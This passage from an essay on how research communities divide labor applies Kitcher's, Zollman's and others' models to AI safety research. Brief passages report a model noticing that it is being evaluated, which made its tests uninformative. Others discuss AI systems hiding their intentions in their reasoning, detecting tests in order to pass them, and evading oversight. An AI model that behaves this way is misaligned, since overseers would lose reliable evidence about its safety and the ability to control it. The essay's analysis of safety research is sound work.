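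Kitcher gives a similar argument for theories. Suppose that exactly one of two theories is true, and that the favorite has probability q₁ and its rival q₂. A community that puts everyone on the favorite gains u₁ if the favorite is true and loses u₁ if it is false. A community that divides its members gains a smaller amount, u₂, if the true theory overcomes its current problems, which has probability p, and otherwise gains nothing. Dividing is better when

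p × u₂ > (q₁ − q₂) × u₁

At 51 to 49, the right-hand side is only 0.02u₁, so dividing is almost always better. At 90 to 10, it is 0.8u₁, and dividing is better only if it is nearly sure to succeed and worth nearly as much as being right from the start. This result depends on Kitcher's assumption that being wrong is as bad as being right is good. If being wrong were nine times as bad as being right is good, the right-hand side would fall to zero, and a community that was 90% sure should still divide. An optimist who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10% could be in that position and, if so, should want some people to work on preventing one.

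### How the hope of credit spreads people out

To explore whether researchers could reach a good split without a monarch, Kitcher imagines a neighboring country whose chemists care only about winning a prize for the discovery. If a method succeeds, everyone who used it is equally likely to win, so a chemist's chance of winning is the method's chance of success divided by the number of people using it.

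When all 20 chemists do crystallography, each has a 2.59% chance of winning the prize. The first to switch to guesswork would have a 2.85% chance, so one of them switches. A second chemist can then raise their chance from 2.69% to 2.72% by switching too. A third would lower their chance from 2.78% to 2.59%, so the community settles with 18 chemists doing crystallography and 2 trying guesswork.

| Crystallography | Guesswork | Chance of success | What produces this split |
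|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 0.519 | Everyone backs the likelier method |
| 18 | 2 | 0.555 | Everyone seeks a share of the credit |
| 13 | 7 | 0.5875 | A planner maximizes the group's chance |
| 10 | 10 | 0.569 | A planner divides the group evenly |

The egoists do better than the high-minded chemists, but they achieve only about half of the possible improvement. Too few of them switch to guessing because each considers their own chance of the prize, not how much they add to the group's chance of success. The eighteenth crystallographer adds very little to the group's chance but is as likely to win the prize as any other crystallographer. With 13 crystallographers and 7 guessers, each crystallographer would have a 3.4% chance of winning and each guesser only 2.2%, so guessers would start returning to crystallography.

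Kitcher's own result for this kind of formula is more favorable to egoism, because he assumes that k is large. About p₁N/(p₁ + p₂) of the egoists then settle on the better method. If k were 1, a handful of people could bring a method close to its maximum chance of success, and the egoists would split 14 to 6, giving the community a 0.899 chance of success. The best possible split would give 0.900, and putting everyone on crystallography would give only 0.600. Competition for credit therefore divides labor well when a few people are enough to give an approach a fair trial, but less well when progress takes many people.

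Altruists could do better than egoists in the original example. If each chemist worked where they would add most to the group's chance of success, they would reach the 13-to-7 split without any prize. Kitcher recognizes this possibility but doubts that real scientists are altruistic enough. The AI safety field, with its ties to effective altruism, may have more altruists than chemistry does, but they would still need to know how each approach's chance of success depends on the number of people working on it.

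Some approaches need a critical mass of researchers. Kitcher models these with an S-shaped curve, on which the first few people achieve little. Suppose six people are enough to reach a method's maximum chance of success, but one person reaches only 7% of it. With all 20 chemists on crystallography, each has a 3.0% chance of the prize. Someone who switched to guesswork alone would have only a 2.2% chance, so nobody switches. If two people switched together, each would have a 3.9% chance, and others would follow until six were trying guesswork. The group's chance of success would rise from 0.6 to 0.9. Kitcher concludes that a laboratory director who can move a whole team at once may free a community stuck on one method. A new AI safety organization that hires several people to work on a neglected idea could have the same effect.

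### The priority rule

In real science, credit goes mostly to whoever makes a discovery first, a custom known as the priority rule. *Novelty vs. Replicability* (Romero 2017), drawing on the sociologist Robert Merton, describes the main reward as recognition from other scientists, such as a prize, a promotion or a disease named after its discoverer. Someone who makes the same discovery slightly later gets little or nothing.

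The priority rule rewards only the first team to make a discovery, which looks unfair to a runner-up who may have worked just as hard. Michael Strevens's *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003) explains the rule by arguing that reward schemes serve to direct researchers to where they benefit society most. The priority rule suits cases where a second success adds little. For example, once one team has found the structure of a molecule, society gains hardly anything when another team finds it again.

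Suppose that crystallography and guesswork could both succeed, independently of each other. Guesswork is then useful only when crystallography fails, so the best split shifts to 16 chemists on crystallography and 4 on guesswork, with a 0.530 chance of success. If an institution paid chemists for what they added to their own method's chance of success, even when the other method had already won, they would settle at 13 to 7, with a chance of 0.522. Too many of them would be working on an answer that someone else was likely to find first. Paying only for winning, as the priority rule does, would make guesswork less attractive. The chemists would then settle at 14 to 6, with a chance of 0.526, if each method were equally likely to finish first when both succeeded. The priority rule thus moves people in the right direction, though here it raises the chance of success by less than half a percentage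 point.

Credit may also encourage openness. Heesen's *Communism and the Incentive to Share in Science* uses a game-theoretic model to argue that scientists who want as much credit as possible will often share their results voluntarily. ("Communism" is Merton's name for the norm that scientists share their work.) But the fear that a rival will publish first can also make people hurry. *What institutional reforms will make science more efficient and reliable?* raises the worry that this makes research sloppy, and reports that the journal eLife and the PLoS journals have offered "scoop protection", which means they will publish findings identical to those already in print. Strevens's *Herding and the quest for credit* (2013) also examines how the rule can go wrong.

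### What researchers would have to know

Each chemist in these examples knows how many people are using each method and exactly how the chance of success depends on that number. Muldoon and Weisberg (2011), in *Robustness and Idealization in Models of Cognitive Labor*, argue that real researchers rarely know either, and that the results of Kitcher and Strevens depend on researchers knowing both.

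They tested this with a computer simulation in which 500 researchers choose between two equally promising projects, one of which is harder and needs more people. The researchers are scattered over a surface, at most about 24 units apart, and distance represents how hard it is to hear about someone else's work. When everyone can see everyone else, the researchers divide much as Strevens predicted, with most on the harder project. When they can see no farther than 12 units, most choose the easier one. Below 7 units, nobody works on the harder project. A researcher who sees only a few of the people on the easier project overestimates how much help it needs.

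Researchers could try to estimate how their whole field is distributed across projects from the colleagues they know, but Muldoon and Weisberg doubt this would work, because people mostly know others who work on similar problems. Researchers would also need the number of people on each project, not just the proportions, and few scientists know how large their field is. Kitcher's assumption may hold in small, close-knit fields like the one that worked out the structure of DNA.

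The chances of success are even harder to know. It isn't obvious what a 0.3 chance of success would mean for a project that people will try only once. Phlogiston chemists, for example, never had any chance of finding the real principles of chemical reactions, because their theory was false. Muldoon and Weisberg conclude that such figures can only be bets, and that scientists have no reason to make the same ones. They gave their simulated researchers opinions about how easy each project was that varied but were correct on average. Between 1% and 7% of the researchers then chose the wrong project, depending on how widely the opinions varied, and nearly 12% did so when the projects differed more in difficulty.

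Those percentages overstate the harm in one respect, because a community can have quite a few people on the wrong approach and lose little. In the original example with the chemists, moving three people from the best split, to 16 to 4, reduces the chance of success by only a percentage point. The loss is much larger when nobody works on an approach, and a small mistake can cause this. If the egoists thought guesswork had a ceiling of 0.27 instead of 0.3, the first person to leave crystallography would expect a 2.57% chance of the prize, slightly less than the 2.59% they already had. Nobody would leave, and the group's chance of success would be back at 0.519.

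Muldoon and Weisberg think the priority rule may make crowding worse, because it gives people who already overvalue the likelier project another reason to choose it. This is a serious objection to treating the rule as a good guide for policy. It doesn't undermine Kitcher's main point, since a community can still need more variety than its members would produce if each chose the project most likely to succeed. Weisberg (2010), in *New Approaches to the Division of Cognitive Labor*, accepts that the models often show a community is right to spread its effort across projects, and turns to simulations in which researchers explore an unknown landscape of approaches.

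### Credit for results that nobody has checked

Strevens also assumes that whoever gets the credit has made a real discovery. Romero objects that researchers get credit when they publish, usually before anyone has repeated the work. Reviewers check whether the methods look sound but don't rerun the experiment.

Romero's main example is a 2011 paper by the psychologist Daryl Bem, which reported nine experiments that seemed to show extrasensory perception. In one, people remembered words better if they practiced them after the memory test. The work involved more than 1,000 participants and met the usual standards of the field. A leading journal published it after two editors and four reviewers examined it. Few psychologists believed the conclusion, but their criticisms of the methods would have applied to most other papers in experimental psychology. Repeating the experiments was a more convincing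 way to settle the matter.

The priority rule gives researchers little reason to repeat experiments, since whoever repeats one cannot be first. Romero cites a large project in psychology in which only about 39% of published findings replicated. Scientists at the biotechnology company Amgen tried to replicate 53 landmark papers in preclinical cancer research and succeeded with 11%. Other researchers had cited the papers that failed to replicate about as often as those that replicated, so the original authors had received credit whether or not their findings held up.

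If only 39% of announced answers were correct, the egoists' 0.555 chance of announcing an answer would be about a 0.22 chance of having a correct one. Moving some of the 18 crystallographers to checking results would then probably do more good than moving them to guesswork. Romero accepts that the priority rule may spread people efficiently over new projects, but he objects that it is inefficient at producing well-tested theories, which are a large part of what an outsider wants from a reliable field.

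### How well the models fit AI safety

Unlike the chemists in Kitcher's model, who know when they have succeeded, AI safety researchers who prevented a catastrophe might never know it, because the world would look much the same if there had been no danger. No one can award a prize for a success that can't be recognized, so researchers earn credit for intermediate results, such as a paper or a better score on a safety test.

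Even intermediate results can be hard to interpret. The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026) gives an example. When the safety organization Apollo Research tested Anthropic's Claude 4.6, the model's output mentioned so often that it was being evaluated that Apollo concluded its tests could not provide reliable evidence of alignment. In his argument about theories, Kitcher assumes that a theory which overcomes all its problems is true, and he calls this assumption "very optimistic". Assuming that a model like this one is aligned because it passes all its tests would be even more optimistic.

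Researchers also disagree about what success would be. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *Position*, a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, distinguish three ideals that people call "AI alignment":

- **Task Reliability:** the system does what its developers want it to do.
- **Social Judiciousness:** the system, as people actually use it, doesn't create or worsen harmful trends in society, such as polarization or discrimination.
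- **Takeover Avoidance:** the system doesn't pursue undesirable effects in the real world. The main worry is a future system that hides its aims until people can no longer interfere.

Progress toward one ideal can set back another. Researchers concerned about misinformation have good reason to stop language models from making things up. Someone worried about a takeover may object that this makes the models more competent without making their aims any safer. Training a model to keep offensive content out of its written reasoning is good for Task Reliability, but it may teach the model to hide its intentions. Jha and colleagues accept that some work, such as filtering harmful material out of training data, could serve several ideals. They argue from analysis and examples, and leave later experiments to measure how often the conflicts occur. Even occasional conflicts are a problem for Kitcher's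 model, because a result that raises the chance of success by one researcher's standard might lower it by another's.

*Standards and the distribution of cognitive labour* (De Langhe and Greiff 2010) examines scientists who have more than one standard of success. In Kitcher's model, scientists all compete for one prize of a fixed size. With several standards, the size of each prize depends on how many people care about the problem, so researchers benefit when others adopt their standard. De Langhe and Greiff compare this to computer operating systems, where a new system struggles, however good it is, because most software is written for its popular rival. Researchers who share a standard may still spread out in search of credit, as Kitcher expected, but the hope of credit no longer ensures variety overall because researchers are drawn to the most widely held standard.

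This seems to describe the relationship between AI safety and AI ethics better than a race between two teams for the same prize. An ethics researcher who shows that a hiring system discriminates earns little credit from people whose main concern is takeover, and the reverse is also true. So variety across the two communities does not show that either has enough variety within it. Almost everyone working on takeover could be trying the same method, even if many other researchers work on AI ethics.

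#### Unknown, shared and combined chances of success

Even people who all want to prevent a takeover don't know the success functions, and the best split depends heavily on them. In the example with 20 researchers and ceilings of 0.6 and 0.3, everyone should work on the more promising method when k is 0.03. The best split is 13 to 7 when k is 0.1, and 10 to 10 when k is 1. Nobody knows which of these values is closest for, say, interpretability, the attempt to understand an AI model's behavior from its internal workings. An outsider who finds most of the field working on one approach therefore can't conclude from the mathematical model alone that the field has made a mistake.

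Approaches can also fail for the same reason. For example, two ways of monitoring an AI system might both rely on its written reasoning, and neither will work if the system learns to hide its intentions there. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the reasoning stays honest. If it does, the better method will work given enough people, and the other has a 50% chance of being workable at all. The ceilings are still 0.6 and 0.3, but the weaker method can now succeed only where the better one could succeed too. With k at 0.1, the 13 to 7 split that was best for the chemists now gives a 0.478 chance that at least one method works, while putting everyone on the better method gives 0.519.

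The number of different methods is therefore a poor measure of diversity, because different methods may depend on the same assumptions. This is similar to the problem of copied opinions, but methods can share a weakness even if their inventors have never met.

In other cases a community needs several approaches at once. A test that detects dangerous behavior isn't enough if nobody can stop the system, and a way to stop it isn't enough if nobody knows when to use it. If both methods have to succeed, and their chances are independent, the chance of overall success is

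0.6(1 − e^(−0.1n)) × 0.3(1 − e^(−0.1(20 − n)))

The chance of success is highest with a 10 to 10 split, at 0.072. The less promising method should therefore get half of the people, whatever the ceilings are, because they only multiply the whole expression. Putting everyone on the more promising method gives no chance of success, and the 18 to 2 split that credit-seeking produced gives only 0.027. The prize that divided the chemists would guide researchers poorly here, because a partial solution would have to earn credit before anyone knew whether the rest would follow.

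AI safety probably includes cases of all these kinds. Bengio and colleagues organize their priorities as defense in depth, in which several layers of protection each have a chance to prevent harm. Where any single layer could stop an accident, the layers resemble rival methods, and the main question is whether they would fail together. But some layers depend on others. Developers rely on risk assessments when deciding whether to release a system, so a bad assessment can undermine everything that follows.

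### Setting priorities by agreement

If individual incentives can't be relied on to divide the work well, researchers can try to agree on what needs doing. The Singapore Consensus is one such attempt. More than 100 people from 13 countries met in Singapore on May 18 and 19, 2026, including academics, AI developers, and members of government safety institutes and civil society groups. The organizers had written a draft based on the International AI Safety Report and other recent lists of priorities. A steering committee of 14 and the participants commented on the draft over several rounds, and the final version appeared in July.

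Bengio and colleagues divide technical safety research into four areas:

- **Risk assessment:** measuring how likely and how severe a harm is.
- **Development:** building systems that are trustworthy and secure.
- **Control:** monitoring systems after deployment and intervening when necessary.
- **Societal resilience:** preparing society for failures and misuse.

Societal resilience became a separate area only in 2026, after a year of increasing incidents of misuse and malfunction. A group that reviews its priorities together can make such a change quickly, whereas researchers who choose topics for the credit they bring might have waited until someone had become known for work in the new area.

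Unlike competition, agreement can draw attention to work that brings no one much glory. Bengio and colleagues call for shared reporting of incidents and for secure facilities where outsiders can test AI systems. They also identify "areas of mutual interest", where rivals lose little by cooperating, and compare these to the safety information that Boeing and Airbus share. In terms of Kitcher's model, this work benefits the whole group but gives the people who do it only a small chance of the prize.

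The Consensus is still far from the philosopher-monarch's plan. Its summary lists priorities in seven policy areas, from cyberattacks to loss of control, but doesn't state how many people each needs or which crowded topics researchers should leave. Some of the priorities may also conflict, such as reducing sycophancy (models' tendency to affirm users' harmful beliefs) and preventing models from undermining human control. Jha and colleagues point out that giving models better access to the truth, which could make them less sycophantic, might also make them more aware of their own situation and so better at evading oversight.

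A search for broad agreement may also leave out the ideas that a community most needs a few people to pursue. Du Toit would probably not have got continental drift onto a consensus list of priorities for geology in 1930. The Singapore list is long enough to include some less conventional ideas, such as using AI systems that don't act as agents to guard those that do, but an idea with only three supporters would be less likely to get on it.

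An outsider also should not count the participants as 100 independent judges of what matters. They commented on a common draft, and Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the report on which much of that draft was based, also sat on the steering committee. Their agreement is weaker evidence that the list is correct than that people from rival companies and countries can all work from it.

Even a perfect list would help only if it changed what people do. Bengio and colleagues write that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that better methods won't be enough unless developers have stronger incentives to use them. *Some remarks on the division of cognitive labor* argues that a good distribution of labor depends on more than an invisible hand, because institutions inside and outside science also influence who works on what. Scientists trained in one method are often hard to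 move to another, so the choice of whom to train and recruit may matter more than later attempts to persuade them to switch.

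## Simulations of communication and diversity in research communities

The chemists in Kitcher's model choose a method once and keep it whatever they learn. Real researchers hear about each other's results and switch when an approach starts to look bad, so the division of labor in a community also depends on who hears which results and how soon. Formulas become unmanageable when many people keep influencing each other, so philosophers mostly study the problem with computer simulations, in which imaginary researchers follow simple rules over thousands of runs.

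### Two treatments and four researchers

The philosopher Kevin Zollman's 2007 paper *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* applies a model by the economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal to science. In its introductory example, four medical researchers choose between an old treatment, whose success rate they know, and a new one that may be better or worse. The researchers, A to D, put the chance that the new treatment is better at 33%, 49%, 51% and 66%. Each uses the treatment they think is better, so only C and D try the new one.

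Suppose the new treatment is better, but C and D both get disappointing results. Each such result has a 40% chance of occurring if the new treatment is better and a 60% chance if it is worse, so by Bayes' theorem it multiplies the odds that the new treatment is better by 0.4/0.6, or two-thirds. If all four researchers hear about both results, their probabilities fall to 18%, 30%, 32% and 46%. They now all prefer the old treatment, and they learn nothing about the new one by using it, so they never discover their mistake. The chance that C and D both get disappointing results in this case is 16% (0.4 × 0.4).

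If D had not heard about C's result, D would still have put the chance at about 56% and run another trial of the better treatment.

The full simulation repeats three steps:

1. Each researcher picks the treatment they think is better and tries it many times.
2. They see their own results and those of their neighbors in a network.
3. They update their probabilities by Bayes' theorem.

A run ends when everyone has gone back to the old treatment, or when everyone is more than 99.99% sure that the new one is better. The new treatment is always better, so the second ending is correct.

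Zollman compared three networks. In the cycle, researchers sit in a circle and hear only from their two neighbors. The wheel is the same except that one member exchanges results with everyone. In the complete network, everyone hears from everyone. Over 10,000 runs at each group size, the cycle reached the truth most often and the complete network least often, but the complete network was much faster when it succeeded.

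Zollman then tested every possible network of three to six people. Among the six-person networks, the share of possible links that existed predicted success better than any other common measure, and networks with fewer links succeeded more often. They did better because one person's unlucky results reached fewer of the others. When only one person was still trying the new treatment, a complete six-person network was almost three times as likely as the most reliable sparse one to have nobody trying it in the next round.

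### How far the Zollman effect reaches

*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) named the cycle's advantage over the complete network the Zollman effect and examined its limits. In Zollman's runs the old treatment worked 50% of the time and the new one 50.1%, a difference that is very hard to detect. A researcher who tries the new treatment 1,000 times can expect 501 successes, but chance typically moves the count by about 16 in either direction. About 46% of such batches have fewer than 500 successes and so count as evidence against the better treatment.

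If the new treatment worked 52.5% of the time, only about 5% of batches would be misleading. Rosenstock and colleagues found that the Zollman effect had vanished by that success rate when ten researchers each ran 1,000 trials per round. Even at 51%, the cycle's advantage was less than two percentage points. The effect also shrank in larger groups and grew when researchers collected less data per round. With 100 researchers and the original success rate of 50.1%, the complete network was right in 99.12% of runs and the cycle in all of them. But the cycle took 1,977 rounds on average, compared with 20 for the complete network.

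So the effect occurs in the model only when a few people are trying to tell two similar options apart with little data. Some AI safety problems may be like this. A dozen researchers comparing two monitoring methods, with a handful of expensive experiments each, could easily drop the better one after poor early results. Advising them to stop talking to each other would still be odd, because they are already short of data, and in a field that moves as fast as AI, a hundredfold delay could do more harm than the occasional mistake.

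Rosenstock and colleagues recommend other ways to keep a group from settling too early. Researchers can be more stubborn or occasionally try the option they think is worse, and the group can set strict standards for how much data it takes to reject a theory. These remedies let everyone use all the data. They also note that in a related model by Holman and Bruner, well-connected networks do better than sparse ones when some members are biased and simply want to win the others over. Since some AI researchers work for companies with a stake in the answer, this seems a serious reason not to isolate researchers from each other.

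Zollman later concluded that a community needs "transient diversity", meaning that its members disagree for long enough to test the options properly and then agree. This conclusion held up across all the models that Rosenstock and colleagues discussed. In *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?*, Wu and O'Connor (2022) warn that the mechanisms that keep people on different theories can do harm by delaying agreement on a successful one.

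Some evidence comes from real people. *Beliefs and Social Networks* (Zollman 2025) reviews several experiments in which volunteers in artificial networks searched for good solutions to a problem. Limiting what they could see of each other's work sometimes improved the group's performance, because the volunteers tried a wider range of solutions. These were short tasks with a score at the end, so they are more like the simulations than like a research field.

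### Followers and mavericks

Most fields have more than two options. *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor* (Weisberg and Muldoon, 2009) represents a research topic as a grid of 101 by 101 squares. Each square is an approach, which combines a question, instruments, a method of analysis and background theories. Similar approaches are next to each other. A square's height represents the significance of the truths that its approach would uncover. Most of the grid is flat, with two hills. Researchers start on the flat part and learn a square's height only by visiting it or from someone who has.

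Weisberg and Muldoon compared three types of researcher. Controls ignore everyone else and try to walk uphill. Followers prefer nearby squares that others have visited and found to be good. Mavericks prefer squares that nobody has visited. In the published results, ten mavericks took 80 cycles on average to find both peaks, while ten controls took about 6,000 when they succeeded. Ten followers never found both. Even 400 followers explored only 17% of the area of the hills, but adding ten mavericks raised this to 28%. Weisberg and Muldoon concluded that mavericks stimulate followers. Assuming also that mavericks cost more, they argued that the best community would have many followers and a few mavericks.

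Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson (2015), in *Epistemic Landscapes, Optimal Search, and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, read the code and found that programming errors caused much of this. On flat ground, controls stood still 98% of the time. Followers moved to a visited square if it was at least as good as their own, when the rule should have required it to be better. A lone follower on flat ground would therefore step back and forth between two squares forever, so it is unsurprising that followers benefited from having other agents around.

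With the errors fixed, ten controls found both peaks in every run, in 107 steps on average. Ten mavericks found both in 75% of runs, averaging 121 steps when they did. In groups of 200, controls had explored 89% of the hills after 500 steps, mavericks 51% and followers 29%. Mavericks also no longer stimulated followers to explore more. A hundred followers explored 23% of the hills on their own and 21% when 50 mavericks joined them, so the mavericks made all the extra discoveries themselves.

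This is a useful warning about simulations in general. The original paper had been in print for six years and widely cited before anyone published the correction. Alexander and colleagues could correct the paper because Weisberg and Muldoon had made their code available.

#### Explorers and extractors

A better model does support the idea that a field needs both pioneers and people who build on their work. Thoma (2015), in *The epistemic division of labor revisited*, argues that the followers in the original model were implausible even as a description of researchers, because they spent so much time repeating others' work, which gained them nothing in the model. The economist John Hicks, for example, did not repeat Keynes's *General Theory* after reading it. Thoma's "extractors" instead do new work as close as possible to the best existing work, and "explorers" do new work as far as possible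 from everyone else's.

The results depended on how far researchers could see and move. When they could move only to adjacent squares, groups of 40 explorers did better than mixed groups for most of the run. They had found 15% of the total significance after 50 rounds, while an even mix had found 8%. When researchers could see and move three squares or more, mixed groups were best. Thoma (2013), in *Explorers, Extractors, and the Benefits of Diversity in Science*, an earlier draft, gives figures for a range of ten squares:

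| Group of 40, after 50 rounds | Share of total significance found |
|---|---|
| All extractors | 25% |
| 40% explorers, 60% extractors | 42% |
| All explorers | 20% |

At short range, extractors rarely noticed the explorers who had found a hill. At a range of ten, explorers led the way and extractors covered the ground around them. But when everyone could see and move across the whole grid, progress slowed again because all the extractors crowded onto the higher hill and neglected the other.

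An outsider judging AI safety needs to know whether people who develop established methods can learn of unusual work and move toward it. A few eccentric researchers on a distant topic don't help much if nobody reads them. A field may also produce too few such researchers. Thoma found that, at a range of ten, extractors were more than four times as productive as explorers, so someone who cared only about making significant discoveries would choose to be an extractor. Thoma suggests that the prestige and grants that go to novel work may offset this incentive.

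All these landscape models assume that a visitor learns the true height of a square. Alexander and colleagues point out that mavericks could do badly if visitors sometimes misjudged the height. If the first person to reach a peak reports that it is flat, mavericks will avoid it for a long time. A follower or a replicator might go back and find the mistake. Rewards for novelty could therefore help a field explore but also make its errors last longer, which fits Romero's complaint about the priority rule.

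The effect of copying also depends on the shape of the landscape. Alexander and colleagues also simulated researchers with up to 96 yes-or-no beliefs, where the value of each belief depended on which others the person held. A researcher who changed a belief and did better could pass the change on to everyone. When the values were random, copying made almost no difference to how well researchers eventually did, because a change that suits one set of beliefs may not suit another. But copying cut the number of steps needed by about half to four-fifths when the values followed a simple pattern. Nobody knows which of these cases AI safety resembles, so we can't tell from the landscape models how much its researchers should imitate each other.

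### Diverse groups against the best individuals

In 2004, Lu Hong and Scott Page made the bolder claim that a diverse group of problem solvers can beat a group of the best ones. In their simulation, solvers look for high values among 2,000 random numbers arranged in a circle. Each solver has three jump lengths, such as 3, 7 and 11 places. Solvers jump whenever a jump takes them to a higher number, and stop when none does. In a group, the next solver starts where the last one got stuck, until nobody can improve on the result. Ten solvers picked at random scored about two points higher, on a scale of 100, than the ten best individual solvers. The best solvers tended to have similar jumps, so they got stuck in the same places.

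Hong and Page also proved a theorem, often summarized as "diversity trumps ability". The mathematician Abigail Thompson objected in 2014 that its conclusion follows almost directly from its assumptions. The theorem assumes that no solver always succeeds, but that wherever one is stuck, some other solver can make progress. Its "group of the best" consists, in effect, of many copies of a single top solver. Given these assumptions, the result is hardly surprising. If the best solver handles 90% of problems, ten copies of that solver also handle 90%. Ten weaker solvers who each handle 60%, and fail independently, would together miss only 0.4^10 of the problems, or about one in 10,000. Thompson also argued that the simulation demonstrates the benefit of randomness in a search, which computer scientists already knew about.

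Thompson's criticism seems right about the theorem. Experts on a panel differ from each other at least somewhat, so copies of one expert represent them poorly. The more modest point that remains is that people who get stuck in different places can help each other, mainly on difficult problems. Zollman's review notes that when a landscape is smooth, individuals tend to solve the problem on their own, and diversity adds little.

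People of different sexes or nationalities do not necessarily search in different ways. In *Landscapes and Bandits*, Huang separates demographic diversity from diversity in how people approach problems, using a model that combines landscapes with choices like Zollman's. Demographic diversity helped most when group members otherwise approached problems in similar ways.

The relay also works only if everyone can recognize a better answer. In the example with ten weaker solvers, nine may fail and the tenth succeed, and the group adopts the tenth solver's answer because they can all see that it is correct. If they couldn't tell, they would have ten different answers and no way to choose among them. A group of AI researchers with very different backgrounds might be excellent at finding flaws in software, where a flaw is obvious once someone points it out, but they have much less of an advantage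 in estimating the chance of extinction, where a better answer is harder to recognize.

### Good reasoners in a poor group

Each of the four medical researchers updated correctly on the evidence and used the treatment it favored, yet together they abandoned the better treatment. This illustrates one half of the independence thesis, which Conor Mayo-Wilson, Zollman and David Danks named in 2011. They set out four criteria for successful learning in problems like the choice of treatment, and proved that individuals can succeed by these criteria when their group fails, and vice versa.

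A game with marbles shows how people can all reach the wrong answer even when they learn from every colleague. A bag contains mostly red or mostly blue marbles. Each person privately draws three, and then they take turns saying which color they think is more common. Suppose the first three people say "red", and the fourth has drawn two blue marbles and one red. The first speaker must have drawn at least two reds, which at least cancels out the fourth person's draw. The other two announcements reveal less but still favor red, so the fourth person says "red", and so does everyone after them, whatever they have drawn. If the first few draws were unlucky, the whole group is wrong even though its members' draws together contain enough evidence to get the answer right.

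Zollman reports that real groups in experiments also fail to use all the information their members have. Some participants ignore the others' guesses and announce what their own marbles suggest, which helps those who guess after them. A new AI researcher who states a probability of catastrophe only after hearing three senior colleagues' estimates is in the same position as the fourth person to guess. Newcomers would help the field more by writing down their own estimates first.

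Three stubborn doctors can illustrate the other half of the thesis. Each tests only a favorite treatment and never switches. Each learns poorly alone, but anyone who reads all three sets of results will soon know which treatment is best. Zollman's review cites models in which a group benefits from members with unreasonably strong initial opinions, or with confirmation bias, the tendency to favor evidence for what one already believes. However, stubborn people take longer to agree, even when the evidence is clear.

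An outsider therefore can't judge the AI safety field, or its critics, by checking whether individual members are careful and open-minded. A stubborn pessimist or skeptic may be useful to everyone else, as long as they keep producing results that others can see and check.

### Distrust between people who disagree

The researchers in Zollman's simulation believe every result they hear about. In 2018 Cailin O'Connor and James Owen Weatherall changed this. Their researchers trust a result less when it comes from someone whose opinion is far from their own. Let P(E) be the probability a researcher gave to some result E before hearing the report, and d the distance between the two people's opinions. After the report, the researcher's probability that E really happened is

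1 − min(1, d × m) × (1 − P(E))

where m sets how quickly distrust grows. If the two agree completely, d is 0 and the researcher accepts the result as certain. If d × m is 1 or more, the probability stays at P(E), so the report has no effect.

For example, suppose a researcher is 30% sure that the new treatment is better, and a favorable result is 60% likely if it is and 40% likely if it isn't. If the researcher fully trusts a report of a favorable result, their confidence rises to 39%. When m is 2, their confidence rises only to 32% if the report comes from a colleague who is 70% sure, and doesn't change if the colleague is 80% sure or more.

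In the simulation, this can split a community permanently. Some researchers keep testing the new treatment and become almost certain that it is better. Others drop below 50% and go back to the old treatment, so they produce no evidence about the new one. With m at 2, they also ignore everyone who does have evidence, because those researchers' beliefs are now more than 50 points from their own. When m is 1 or less, nobody ignores a colleague completely, and the group eventually agrees.

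It can be reasonable to distrust people who seem badly wrong, since they may well be bad at collecting evidence. That makes the result more troubling, because a community can split permanently without anyone being lazy or dishonest. Zollman's review describes three other families of models, built on quite different rules, that also end in polarization. In all three, people form groups that trust only their own members.

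Opinions about AI catastrophe are so far apart that someone who puts the risk at 1% and someone who puts it at 80% might each dismiss a sound experiment by the other. But an experiment on how current models behave need not depend on either estimate, so such distrust would waste evidence that both could use. It would be a sign of a healthy field if people sometimes changed their minds because of a result from the other side.

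### When no results come back

In all of these models, people get feedback from the world. Doctors who try the new treatment see whether patients recover, and researchers who reach a square learn its height. Sparse networks, explorers and stubborn colleagues all help by keeping people at work until they have enough of this feedback.

Suppose instead that C and D keep using the new treatment, but nobody finds out what happened to the patients. The researchers are equally likely to observe nothing whether the treatment is better or worse, so observing nothing doesn't change their odds. The four stay at 33%, 49%, 51% and 66% forever, no matter who talks to whom.

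Real people would probably influence each other by discussing the matter. Zollman's review describes a simple model, linear pooling, in which people repeatedly move to the average of their own opinion and those they hear. Under very weak assumptions they all end up agreeing. If all four researchers hear each other and weight everyone equally, they settle at just under 50% and give up the new treatment. If the other three hear only D, and D hears all of them, they settle at 53% and adopt it. With A at the center instead, they settle at 46%. They reach a consensus each time without any evidence, and whether they adopt the treatment depends on who is at the center.

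Misleading results are worse than none. Suppose a safety method passes a certain test 95% of the time whether or not it works, because the AI system detects the test and behaves well. Researchers wrongly believe that a method that doesn't work would pass only half the time. Each pass should leave their opinion unchanged, but they multiply their odds that the method works by 0.95/0.5, or 1.9. Starting from 50%, they are 96% confident after five passes. Good communication speeds this up, because everyone sees all five results. A sparse network would only delay the mistake, since there are no accurate results to correct it.

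AI safety researchers work on questions of all these kinds:

| Question | What comes back |
|---|---|
| Does a monitor catch misbehavior that researchers deliberately trained into a model? | A clear answer, since they know what to look for |
| Does a safeguard stop people from extracting dangerous instructions? | A clear answer when an attack succeeds, a weaker one when none has yet |
| How capable will AI systems be in two years? | A clear answer, two years later |
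| Will a method that works on today's models work on the next generation? | An answer each time a new generation arrives |
| Does a model behave well when it believes nobody is testing it? | Results that the model's own behavior may distort |
| Can people keep control of systems far more capable than themselves? | Nothing until such systems exist, and then perhaps too late |

The simulations are most relevant to the first four questions. For those, an outsider can reasonably ask whether a community pursues several methods, whether results reach the people who could use them, and whether anyone returns to an idea after an early failure. For the last question, a community could do all of this well and still have no better answer than it started with.

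Researchers can sometimes test a small version of a question on which they have no feedback. For example, they can have a weak AI model supervise a stronger one on problems whose answers they already know, and measure how often the supervision fails. But they have no feedback yet on how well those results carry over to people supervising a superhuman system.

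## Evidence from fields whose conclusions were later tested

Replication, preregistration and open criticism are useful signs of reliability in AI risk research only if they tended to accompany true conclusions in fields where people later learned the truth. Few studies test this directly. Most measure how often published findings are later confirmed, which at least helps an outsider judge how far to trust a field's ordinary standards.

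### How often published findings hold up

The Open Science Collaboration (2015), in *Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science*, repeated 100 studies from three psychology journals, using the original materials where possible and designs with a high chance of detecting the original effects. The replicators judged that 39% of the effects had held up, which is the figure Romero cites.

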